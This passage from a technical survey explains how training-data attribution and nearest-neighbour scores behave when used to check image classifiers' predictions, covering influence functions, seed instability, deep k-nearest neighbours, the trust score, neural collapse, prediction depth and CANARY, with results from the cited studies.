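However, removing the outliers also removed some relevant examples. In a collection of text messages labelled as spam or legitimate, Nematov and colleagues planted rules such as "all messages in French are spam". When a new message was in French, they measured the share of listed training messages that were also in French, whether those messages followed the rule or broke it. With ten examples per list, the share was 0.82 for influence functions and 0.79 for datamodels, but only 0.3 for relative influence. Messages that break a rule have a high loss, so the penalty excludes some of the examples that shaped the answer.

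The experiment measures the trade-off imperfectly, because the relevance and overlap results came from the photographs and the rule test used the messages. The models also followed the planted rules only 83% to 92% of the time. But the experiment still gives a good reason not to delete outliers from every explanation. An ambiguous training picture may be the right one to show for an ambiguous picture, and a mislabelled training picture may be the cause of the error.

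### Different random seeds give different examples

A network starts training from random numbers and sees its training examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both. Two networks trained with different seeds can be equally accurate but have different influential examples.

K and Søgaard measured how much influence rankings change with the random seed. They trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits to distinguish zeros from ones. For each of 200 test digits, they ranked the training digits by influence in two networks with different seeds and compared the rankings. They also averaged the influence scores over 20 networks and compared the result with the average over 20 others.

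| Method | Rank correlation, single networks | Rank correlation, averages of 20 | Overlap of the top tenth, single networks | Overlap of the top tenth, averages of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | 0.05 | 0.13 | 17% | 26% |
| Influence functions | 0.04 | 0.00 | 29% | 29% |
| TracIn | 0.75 | 0.94 | 62% | 82% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.90 | 0.99 | 62% | 89% |
| Representer points | 0.94 | 1.00 | 68% | 93% |

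Random rankings would have a correlation of 0 and an overlap of 10%. The first row is the most troubling because removing an example and retraining is the usual standard for judging the other methods. If the standard changes with the seed, a poor match with it is weak evidence against a method.

Stability doesn't guarantee correct results either. K and Søgaard poisoned some training examples with a trigger mark and a false label, then checked whether the averaged scores picked out those examples for test inputs with the same mark. All the methods they tested did this for the digits, but only the gradient cosine and two versions of TracIn did it for a similar task with handwritten letters. Representer points failed there, although their rankings had been among the most stable.

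Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, asked whether the effect of one training example stands out from the variation between training runs. They trained small networks ten times with and without each example, took five snapshots from every run, and tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a change. For 500 CIFAR-10 training pictures, the p-values for removal and retraining averaged 0.69, so the effects of most examples could not be distinguished from the variation between runs. With 150 digits from three classes, the average was 0.33. It fell to 0.025 when every run started from the same random numbers and only the order of the examples varied, but rose with larger networks, to 0.37 with one more layer and 0.79 with an image transformer.

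In the same test, the average p-value was 0.003 for gradient cosine and 0.33 for removal and retraining. Nguyen and colleagues call gradient cosine overconfident because it gives nearly the same score in every run, even though the effect it should estimate varies. They found that few pairs of training and test examples had a clear, repeatable effect, and they advise trusting attribution only for such pairs.

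### What influence functions estimate

Bae, Ng and colleagues argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions work better than these comparisons suggest, because removal and retraining is the wrong standard. Retraining starts again from random weights and may reach a quite different solution, while an influence function estimates a small adjustment to the finished network. Engineers also add a damping term to the Hessian to make it invertible, which keeps the estimate close to the existing network.

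Bae and colleagues wrote down the problem that influence functions approximately solve. If $\theta_s$ is the finished network's list of adjustable numbers and $z$ is the example to remove, the answer is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta_s)\;-\;\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the $N$ training examples. The second rewards a higher loss on $z$ to simulate forgetting it, with $\epsilon = 1/N$ for a full removal. The third penalises any change to the network's existing parameters, with its strength set by the damping $\lambda$.

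For a linear classifier, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with actual retraining. For a simple neural network, their correlation with retraining was 0.03, but their correlation with the solution to the problem above was 0.97. Five larger comparisons on handwritten digits gave correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 with that solution and between −0.55 and 0.45 with retraining from scratch. Each network's figures are based on only 20 removed examples, so the individual values are rough, but the gap is wide. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that the gradient methods they tested tracked the effect of one extra training step much better than the effect of retraining.

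When a trained network makes a confident error, influence functions can help identify which training examples its answer is sensitive to, but they are a poor guide to whether deleting those examples and training a new network would remove the error.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend influence functions differently. They treat the network from each training run as one random draw from all the networks that a dataset could produce. Removing an example shifts this distribution slightly, and comparing one pair of runs is too noisy to show the shift. They prove that under certain conditions, a more exact method that follows every training step converges to the influence function, plus a term that the influence function can't capture. In their experiments, that term hardly affected the predictions.

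On this view, removing examples and retraining is a noisy test but still a valid one. When the more exact method was used to predict the effect of removing one example, the predicted and actual effects had almost no correlation for individual networks, but their averages over many seeds clearly agreed. When the researchers used influence functions to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures to delete, scores averaged over ten networks led to higher accuracy after retraining than scores from each network alone.

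Influence functions remained unstable even when K and Søgaard averaged over 20 networks, which seems to be evidence against averaging. But they also reported that small changes in the damping altered their scores a great deal, so their estimates may have contained more noise than averaging over 20 networks could remove. Averaging also gives information about the dataset in general, while someone investigating one deployed network's error may care more about that network than about the average of its possible replacements.

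### Fidelity and agreement in 2026

Randomness doesn't explain every failure. In *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed an example from a single training step and replayed all the other steps exactly as before. This measures the effect of the removal with almost no noise from random seeds. They used it to test methods that estimate the same effect by following the training run step by step.

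Existing versions assume that training uses plain gradient descent, whereas most modern networks use an optimiser called AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each step by them. Correcting the formula for AdamW brought the estimates closer to the measured effects in all the tests:

| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation, old formula | Rank correlation, corrected formula |
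|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining error comes mostly from treating the effect of removing an example as linear. This approximation becomes less accurate with more training steps after the removal and with larger steps, which result from a higher learning rate. At the higher learning rates, even the corrected formula could be almost useless. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help users discard the least reliable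 scores.

Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods and found little agreement between those that use different sources of information. Even related methods can produce different rankings. Influence functions and plain gradient similarity had almost no correlation across the full list of training documents, although they did much better in the easier test with pairs of documents. In individual lists, methods based on shared words often picked documents with the same instruction template. Methods based on gradients or internal representations sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with statements about when the model's knowledge ends, which have little in common except that the model doesn't solve a task.

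### Checks to run before blaming the model

The easiest check is to count how often each training example appears. Suppose an engineer lists the top five examples for 1,000 inputs, drawing on 45,000 training pictures. The lists have 5,000 places, so the average picture appears about 0.1 times. A picture that appears 300 times is probably there because its gradient is large, so its presence is weak evidence about any one prediction. It is still worth inspecting because it may be mislabeled.

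If the 1,000 inputs have known labels, the engineer can also compare how often the top example's label differs from the model's prediction when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. If the two rates are about equal, a mismatch is no evidence against the prediction, whether mismatches are very common or very rare.

Hanawa and colleagues used another quick test, which repeats the search with an untrained network with random weights. If the ranking stays much the same, it can't reflect what the trained network learned. When they compared representations from all the layers of a digit classifier, the rankings from the trained and untrained networks had a correlation of almost 0.8.

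A second attribution method is most useful if it draws on different information. Two gradient methods may share the same bias toward long gradients, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The cosine of the last representations works well alongside the gradient cosine because it doesn't use the predicted label. These two methods measure different things, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong, but it gives the engineer less reason to treat either list as the explanation.

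Repeating the attribution over several seeds takes more compute because it requires new training runs. The first check is whether the new networks make the same error. If only three of ten do, the error was largely due to chance, and the lists from the other seven apply to a different answer. Among the networks that repeat the error, training examples that appear in several lists deserve more trust than those that appear in only one.

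Before concluding that a group of examples caused the error, the engineer should remove the group, retrain with several seeds, and compare how often the error occurs with and without the group. A single retraining run is not enough, because a change of seed alone may make the error disappear.

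## Checking a prediction against its nearest training examples

A system that accepts some predictions and refers the rest needs a number to compare with a threshold, but a mismatch between the predicted and attributed class gives only a yes or no. Two methods from 2018 turned the mismatch into a score. Deep k-nearest neighbours counts the nearby training examples whose label differs from the prediction, and the trust score compares the distances to the nearest examples of two classes. Both can check a network that is already trained, without needing the true class of the new picture.

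### Counting neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours at every layer instead of choosing one. For a new picture $x$, they find the $k$ training pictures with the highest cosine similarity at each layer and note their labels. Then they take each class $j$ in turn and count the neighbours that have some other label:

$$a_j(x) = \sum_{\lambda} \bigl|\{\, y \in \Omega_\lambda : y \neq j \,\}\bigr|$$

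Here $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of $k$ labels found at layer $\lambda$. A low count means that the training data support class $j$.

The neighbours at early layers often come from several classes even for easy pictures, so it's unclear how high a count should cause concern. Papernot and McDaniel therefore compare the count with those of a calibration set of labelled pictures that the network didn't train on. The p-value of class $j$ is the share of calibration pictures whose count for their true class is at least as high as $a_j(x)$. This comparison comes from conformal prediction, a statistical framework for judging how well a new case fits earlier ones.

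Suppose a network with four layers labels a photograph "dog". With $k=75$, the search returns 300 neighbours, 75 from each layer, of which 135 are dogs, 110 are cats and 55 belong to other classes. The count for dog is 165, the number of neighbours that are not dogs. If 15 of 750 calibration pictures have a count of at least 165 for their true label, the p-value of dog is 15/750, or 0.02. The count for cat is 190, and if 6 calibration pictures reach that, the p-value of cat is 6/750, or 0.008.

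The method outputs the class with the highest p-value, which here is dog. This can differ from the network's prediction, so deep k-nearest neighbours is a separate classifier. It was about as accurate as the network on handwritten digits (99.1% against the network's 99.2%), photographs of house numbers (90.9% against 90.6%) and traffic signs (93.6% against 93.4%).

### Credibility and "confidence"

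Papernot and McDaniel attach two numbers to each answer. The credibility is the highest p-value, which is 0.02 for the photograph above. Their "confidence" is 1 minus the second-highest p-value, or 0.992, and is not computed from softmax.

Dog fits the photograph badly, but cat fits even worse, so the "confidence" is high. Softmax has the same weakness when it gives a fox a high probability of being a dog. Credibility avoids this weakness because it compares the photograph's support with that of all the calibration pictures, not with the support for the runner-up class. Papernot and McDaniel found that their "confidence" was high for most inputs, so they concentrated on credibility.

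A credibility of 0.02 means that only 2% of the calibration pictures had so little support for their true class, not that the answer has a 2% chance of being right. If new pictures resemble the calibration pictures, the p-value of the true class will be 0.1 or lower for at most about a tenth of them. The credibility can't be lower than that p-value, so a system that refers every picture with a credibility of 0.1 or less to a person will refer at most about a tenth of such pictures. This limits the human work, but it doesn't determine how many of the system's errors are among the referred pictures.

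### Unfamiliar and altered pictures

Papernot and McDaniel tested the score on pictures unlike the training data. They summarise the result as a credibility below 10%, against 20% to 50% for softmax, but the first figure holds only for the network trained on handwritten digits:

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
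| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 pictures | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

These averages are encouraging, but they are a weak comparison because the two scores are distributed differently. On ordinary house numbers, softmax confidence was nearly always above 0.8, while credibility was spread over the whole range. Halving every softmax confidence would also lower the averages in the last column, without making unfamiliar pictures easier to pick out. Comparing how the two scores rank the pictures, for example with AUROC, would be more informative.

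Deep k-nearest neighbours also helped with adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly to make a network fail. One attack cut the network's accuracy on house numbers to 4.7%, but the method still classified 80.5% of the altered pictures correctly. Against another attack that was equally damaging to the network, the method classified only 17.9% correctly. Papernot and McDaniel attribute the correct classifications to the early layers, where an altered picture's neighbours still tend to come from its original class.

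An attacker who knows about the method can target those layers. Papernot and McDaniel altered pictures so that the first-layer representations resembled those of another class, and this fooled the method on 70% of the house numbers and 19.6% of the handwritten digits. Many of the altered pictures had become ambiguous to people as well.

Papernot and McDaniel argue for searching every layer because any misclassified picture starts out in its correct class, so some layer must have moved it toward the wrong one. This is plausible for an altered picture, since the network classified the original correctly. But an ordinary photograph of an unusual cat may have dogs as its nearest neighbours from the first layer on, so searching every layer would show no change from cat to dog.

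Some apparent errors with high credibility turned out not to be errors. Papernot and McDaniel looked for digits where the method's prediction had high credibility but contradicted the label, and found pictures with wrong or doubtful labels, such as a handwritten 4 labelled as a 9.

They also examined a real error by a large image network, which had classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training pictures of basketball showed players with a ball of similar colour, often in the air. After the researchers cropped out the ball, the answer changed to "racket", and the nearest training pictures showed tennis players on green lawns. The ball probably contributed to the first answer. However, the search covered only the predicted class, so its results could help explain the answer but could not provide evidence against it.

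*DANCE* (2026), which describes a newer neighbour-based score, still uses a one-layer version of the method with 75 neighbours as a baseline.

### The trust score

Jiang and colleagues measure distances instead of counting labels. Their method has two steps:

1. In each class, find the training examples in the sparsest surroundings and discard a chosen share of them. An example's surroundings are sparse if it takes a large radius to enclose ten examples of its class.
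2. Divide the new picture's distance to the nearest remaining example of any other class by its distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class.

Written as a formula, the trust score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x,\ \text{nearest other class})}{d(x,\ \text{predicted class})}$$

If a classifier answers "dog" when the nearest remaining dog is 8 units away and the nearest remaining cat is 2 units away, the score is 2/8, or 0.25. A score below 1 means that some other class is nearer than the predicted one.

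The first step matters because a single odd example can determine the score. Suppose the cat at distance 2 is actually a mislabelled dog. It will often lie far from the other training cats, so the filter may discard it. If the next-nearest cat is 12 units away, the score rises to 12/8, or 1.5, and the warning disappears. But the filter could also discard a correctly labelled photo of an unusual cat, which may be the only evidence that the answer is wrong.

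The score uses the predicted class but not its probability, so it works for any kind of classifier. The distances can be computed on the raw input or on a representation at any layer.

### Agreement with the best possible classifier

Jiang and colleagues proved a theorem about when the score can be relied on. It compares the classifier $h$ with the Bayes-optimal classifier $h^*$, which always chooses the most probable class for an input and so makes the fewest errors possible. They assume that if an input is clearly nearer to one class's dense region than to another's, the nearer class is also the more probable one. "Clearly" means that the ratio of the two distances is below $1-\gamma$, for some margin $\gamma$. With enough training data, and leaving out an error term that shrinks as the data grow, it follows with high probability that

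$$\xi(x) < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; h(x)\neq h^*(x), \qquad \frac{1}{\xi(x)} < 1-\gamma \;\Rightarrow\; h(x)=h^*(x)$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.2, a score below 0.8 means that the best possible classifier would give a different answer, and a score above 1.25 means that it would give the same one. The theorem doesn't determine which is true for scores between 0.8 and 1.25. The example's score of 0.25 is well below 0.8, so "dog" would not be the best answer.

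Even the best possible prediction can be wrong. If 60% of a set of blurred photographs show dogs, 40% show cats, and nothing distinguishes them, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "dog" every time and is wrong on 40% of them. A high trust score would indicate that "dog" is the sensible prediction, but it couldn't identify which photographs show cats. Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem concerns unreasonable decisions rather than errors as such.

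The check also relies heavily on the assumption that the nearer class is the more probable one, which may be false if the distances are computed in a poor representation.

### Tables of data, and pictures

Jiang and colleagues trained neural networks, random forests (collections of decision trees) and logistic regression models on five small datasets in table form, then ranked the predictions by trust score and by confidence. The trust score was consistently better than confidence at identifying both correct and wrong predictions, but its advantage shrank as they trained a separate digit classifier to higher accuracy.

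On larger image datasets, the trust score was little or no better than the model's confidence, and Jiang and colleagues describe the result on CIFAR-100 as essentially negative. It made little difference whether they measured distances between logits, between representations from the preceding layer, or between versions of those representations compressed to 20 numbers.

High dimensionality is a likely reason. Suppose the distances of 2 and 8 come from the few numbers in a representation that reflect the class, and that hundreds of irrelevant numbers add 400 to every squared distance. The distances become $\sqrt{404}\approx 20.1$ and $\sqrt{464}\approx 21.5$, and the score rises from 0.25 to 0.93. The evidence against "dog" remains, but such a small difference between the distances could easily arise by chance.

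The theory has a similar problem. The bound on how accurately the filter finds a class's dense region includes a term that shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(2D)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $D$ the number of dimensions. Halving this term takes $2^{2D}$ times as many examples, or 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times as many in 20. If the data lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions, only that surface's dimensions count. Photographs probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, but that apparently wasn't enough to avoid the problem in these experiments.

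### Learning how much to rely on the neighbours

The trust score ignores the softmax output, which often contains useful information. In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) combine neighbour distances with the softmax output in NeighborAgg. For each class, the method finds the $K$ nearest training examples and converts their distances into similarities. A small network then learns from labelled validation data how to weight all the similarities and softmax probabilities. The network's output for the predicted class is the new score.

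Part of their results, as AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones:

| Data | Classifier | Confidence | Trust score | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | Logistic regression | 0.853 | 0.958 | 0.991 |
| Letter recognition | Random forest | 0.939 | 0.910 | 0.965 |
| Credit card default | Logistic regression | 0.652 | 0.616 | 0.676 |
| Credit card default | Random forest | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.693 |
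| Handwritten digits | Image network | 0.905 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image network | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.875 |

The trust score looks less reliable in Xiong and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones. They report nine combinations of tabular dataset and classifier in detail, and confidence beat the trust score in six, including all three with a random forest. But the trust score did better than confidence on digits and CIFAR-10, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. The quality of the confidence score also matters. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.837 in their experiments, compared with 0.923 for Gogulapati's network, which left the trust score more room to improve on it.

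Unlike the other two scores, NeighborAgg has the advantage of learning from labelled validation data. To test whether the neighbours themselves helped, Xiong and colleagues trained one version on the softmax output alone and another on the similarities alone. The full method beat both on all seven tabular datasets they tried. On a dataset of satellite measurements, it learned to rely more on the neighbours for classes where it relied less on the softmax output. Newer work compares such scores with confidence to test whether these gains hold more widely.

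### Why the last layer tends to repeat the answer

Most searches for neighbours use the last representation before the output, where pictures of the same class lie closest together. As a result, the neighbours look convincing but are less useful as a check.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies every training picture correctly. In three types of network and on seven image collections, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

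- The last representations of all the training pictures in a class shrink toward a single point, the class mean.
- The class means move to equal distances from the overall mean and spread out as far from one another as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
- The output weights for each class line up with its mean.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest mean.

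The last change follows from the two before it. If $h$ is the new picture's representation and $\mu_c$ is the mean of class $c$, both measured from the overall mean, then

$$\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the same for every class, and so is the third, because the means have the same length. The class with the nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest $h\cdot\mu_c$. Since the output weights are proportional to the means, that class also has the largest logit.

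Under complete collapse, the nearest neighbours in the last layer would always match the network's prediction. All the training dogs would be at one point and all the training cats at another, so a cat misclassified as a dog would be nearest to the dogs' point, and all its neighbours would be dogs. The trust score would be at least 1 for every prediction, right or wrong, and would vary only with the distances to the class means, which also determine the logits. Training that pushes toward collapse also widens the margins, so it can make a network more confident and its neighbours less informative.

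According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest representations in real networks usually vary less within a class than intermediate ones but don't collapse exactly. Because some spread remains among the training pictures, the nearest one can belong to a different class from the predicted one. In Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test, the training example with the highest cosine similarity in the last layer of a small CIFAR-10 network had the predicted class only 78% of the time.

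*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse of the training pictures does not carry over to test pictures, for example in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. This is of limited help to the search, because the search returns training pictures. A new picture's neighbours come from the nearest tight cluster, even if the picture lies far from every class mean.

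### Earlier layers and backgrounds

Earlier layers may retain evidence that the last layer has lost. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found some collapse in most intermediate layers, but usually less in earlier layers than in deeper ones. In *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026), simple classifiers fitted to the representations of two CIFAR-10 networks were usually most accurate one or two blocks below the top, so the final block had apparently discarded something useful. But that experiment measured accuracy, and a layer that is good for classifying images may not reveal the full network's errors.

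Early layers also respond to features that have little to do with the class. Dong and colleagues' automobile had neighbours in the early layers that shared its blue and white colours. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, studied this more systematically with misleading cues, such as a background that usually goes with one kind of bird. They trained pairs of networks that shared some layers. The shared layers learned from pictures with the cue and the remaining layers from pictures without it, or the other way round. They used the errors on clean pictures to measure how much each part of the network contributed to the problem.

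The early and later layers both contributed, the early ones mostly by encoding the cue and the later ones mostly by losing features of the object itself. This pattern varied widely between datasets and types of network.

Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that a nearest-neighbour search could mislead at both early and late layers, though they did not look at nearest neighbours themselves. Suppose a network correctly identifies a duck photographed in a forest. At an early layer, the duck's neighbours may be forest birds because of the trees, which would wrongly suggest an error. If the network instead calls the duck a forest bird, its late layers may have lost the shape of the bill, in which case the neighbours there will also be forest birds and the search will miss the error. An engineer therefore can't assume that a layer that works for one network will work for another.

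### The layer at which the neighbours settle

Adding up the neighbours over all layers, as deep k-nearest neighbours does, hides where they disagreed. The 165 disagreeing neighbours in the worked case could be spread evenly over the four layers, or 150 of them could be in the first two. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure this directly. At each layer, they take a vote among the 30 nearest training pictures. The prediction depth is the first layer from which every later vote, including that layer's own, matches the network's final answer:

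$$\mathrm{PD}(x) = \min\{\,l : v_i(x) = \hat y(x)\ \text{for all}\ i \ge l\,\}$$

where $v_i$ is the vote at layer $i$ and $\hat y$ is the network's answer. If the votes from layer 0 (the input) to layer 5 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is 3. The dog vote at layer 1 doesn't count, because the vote changed again afterwards. Nobody needs to know the true class to compute this.

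Predictions with a low depth were more often right on all four image datasets that Baldock and colleagues used. The logits already contain part of this information. In one type of network trained on CIFAR-10, the average depth of a test picture correlated at −0.70 with the gap between its two largest logits, so pictures whose neighbours settled early also tended to get confident answers.

Low depth goes with consistent answers, not always with correct ones. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on different random parts of the data, so that each picture was sometimes in the training set and sometimes new to the network. When a picture is in the training set, the network nearly always learns to output its label, so its depth then reflects how early its neighbours match that label. Comparing the two depths gives four extreme cases, which they illustrate with CIFAR-10 birds:

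| Depth when new | Depth when in training | Type | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue background |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird |

The birds in flight are the hardest errors to catch. The network mistakes them for aeroplanes, and the nearest-neighbour votes favour aeroplane at every layer, so a misclassified picture doesn't always start out among its own class. Deep k-nearest neighbours would probably give such a bird high credibility as an aeroplane. Retraining with other seeds wouldn't help much either, because the networks tend to repeat the same mistake.

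Pictures of ostriches are the opposite case. Their nearest training examples in the early layers tend to be birds, and the error appears only in the later layers. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 pictures closest to this extreme and replaced the network's answer with the vote of the nearest training examples at layer 4. This raised accuracy on those pictures from 25% to 98%.

That figure shows that the network contained the evidence, but it is of little help in finding such errors in use. The researchers selected the pictures partly for their low prediction depth in training, so the early neighbours matched the true label. This selection made a correct vote at layer 4 very likely, and it required knowing the label. For a new picture with a high prediction depth, nobody can tell whether the early vote or the final answer is right.

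Prediction depth is still used to measure difficulty, for example in the analysis tool described in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Baldock and colleagues expected their results to extend beyond images. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found no evidence that language models compute more deeply for harder questions, but it measured how much the later layers contributed, not the layer at which the nearest-neighbour prediction settled.

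An irrelevant feature that is easy to recognise can also produce a low prediction depth. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) added a white patch to pictures of handwritten Japanese characters, in a different place for each class. A network trained on these pictures had an average prediction depth of 1.1, compared with 5.3 for one trained on the originals. The network had learned to rely on the patch, and its accuracy on characters without one was only about 8%.

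Murali and colleagues found a real case in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays of the condition show one. In a network trained to detect collapsed lungs, many predictions settled at very early layers, and heat maps showed those layers responding to drains and other irrelevant objects. The network separated sick from healthy patients with an AUROC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. They therefore treat a cluster of predictions that settle at very early layers as a warning sign when the task is hard even for specialists.

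## Whether nearest examples add to what confidence already says

A score based on training examples can rank errors well and still add nothing to confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 90 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are right. One check of the nearest examples might flag every prediction at 0.6 and none at 0.9. Another might flag half of the wrong predictions and a tenth of the right ones at both levels of confidence. Each check alone has an AUROC of 0.70, the same as confidence. Combining the first check with confidence leaves the AUROC at 0.70, because the check only repeats the split by confidence, while combining the second with confidence raises it to 0.80.

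Kalita and Singh proved a general version of this. Let $z$ be the logits and $s$ an extra score. If, among predictions with the same logits, $s$ is distributed alike for right and wrong answers, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid z, s) = P(\text{right}\mid z)$$

and no score computed from both can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone. They state this for scores that come from altering the picture, but the argument also holds for distances to training examples. Confidence is only one number computed from the logits, so an extra score may also help by recovering something that the other logits contain.

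### Unusual inputs with the same confidence

Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, found that predictions with similar confidence are less accurate when the input is unusual. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x\mid y)$$

where $P(x\mid y)$ is the probability density of $x$ within class $y$. The value is high if the input would be improbable in every class. To estimate it, they fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the last representations of each class's training examples. A network may be equally confident about a photograph of a golden retriever and one of a toy hog, but the toy is unlike anything it saw in training.

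Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each level of atypicality and found that the temperatures were higher for more atypical inputs, so they proposed a correction in which temperature depends on atypicality. For example, suppose two pictures have a confidence of 0.95 in a two-class task. If the correction leaves the typical picture alone and divides the unusual picture's logits by 1.5, the unusual picture's confidence drops to 0.88.

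However, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured calibration and accuracy, not error ranking. They also define typicality by the class that fits best, whichever class the network predicted, so an ordinary cat still counts as typical if the network labels it "dog".

### How CANARY combines distance with confidence

Shin and Kim compare each picture with training examples of the predicted class, and try to measure only what confidence misses. Their method, CANARY, works on a finished network and has four steps:

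1. Take the last representations of the training pictures that the network classifies correctly and find the 512 directions in which they vary most (a technique called principal component analysis). These directions contain most of the differences between classes. Remove them from every representation and keep the remainder.
2. For a new picture, measure the distance $d$ from its remainder to the 100th-nearest remainder among the training pictures of the predicted class.
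3. Convert the distance and the confidence to percentiles, using validation pictures that the network classifies correctly. The distance percentile $s_d$ is the share of these pictures with a larger distance, and the confidence percentile $s_c$ is the share with a confidence no higher than the new picture's.
4. Combine the two percentiles into one score.

In symbols, the remainder and the final score are

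$$u(x) = (I - VV^{\top})(h-\mu), \qquad S = w\ln s_c + (1-w)\ln s_d$$

where $h$ is the representation, $\mu$ is the mean representation, the columns of $V$ are the removed directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. Shin and Kim choose the weight $w$ that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation pictures and keep it fixed in all later tests. It is 0.95 for ViT-B/16 and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, a network whose confidence ranks errors less well.

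Suppose picture A has a confidence percentile of 0.60 and a distance percentile of 0.05, which means it is unusually far from the predicted class. Picture B has a confidence percentile of 0.50 and a distance percentile of 0.60. With $w = 0.95$, A ranks higher, scoring $0.95\ln 0.60 + 0.05\ln 0.05 = -0.64$ against −0.68 for B. With $w = 0.70$, B ranks higher, scoring −0.64 against −1.26 for A. The distance therefore changes the order much more often in EfficientNet-B4 than in ViT-B/16.

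### What the combination gained

Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network faced 77 test conditions with a distribution shift. Of these, 75 were corruptions such as noise and blur (15 kinds at five strengths). The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects in other forms, such as toys and origami. The average AUROCs for three of the networks were:

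| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY, including confidence | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

None of the example-based scores beat confidence on these averages when used alone. The combination, CANARY, beat it slightly. Out of 10,000 pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction by ViT-B/16, confidence ranks the correct one higher in 8,537 and CANARY in 8,545. For EfficientNet-B4, CANARY ranks 88 more pairs correctly than confidence does.

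The gains are small but consistent. CANARY matched or beat confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions when the measure was the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages and compared with that of an ideal ranking. It did so in 379 conditions by AUROC, with a largest loss of 0.0002. The trust score matched or beat confidence in 17 conditions by AUROC and lost by as much as 0.133. The 385 conditions are not independent tests, though, since most are corruptions of the same kinds of picture.

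CANARY is also not always the best choice. On ImageNet-A with ConvNeXt-B, the trust score alone reached 0.734, ahead of CANARY at 0.712 and confidence at 0.698. It is hard to know in advance when a score like that will do well.

The gains tended to be larger where confidence ranked errors less well on ordinary validation pictures. To check whether this was just a difference between architectures, Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. Under shift, CANARY added 0.0008 in the version whose confidence had a validation AUROC of 0.878 and 0.0042 in the version where it was 0.865. This supports their explanation, but the final training may also have changed how much useful information the representations contained.

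### Why class separation adds almost nothing

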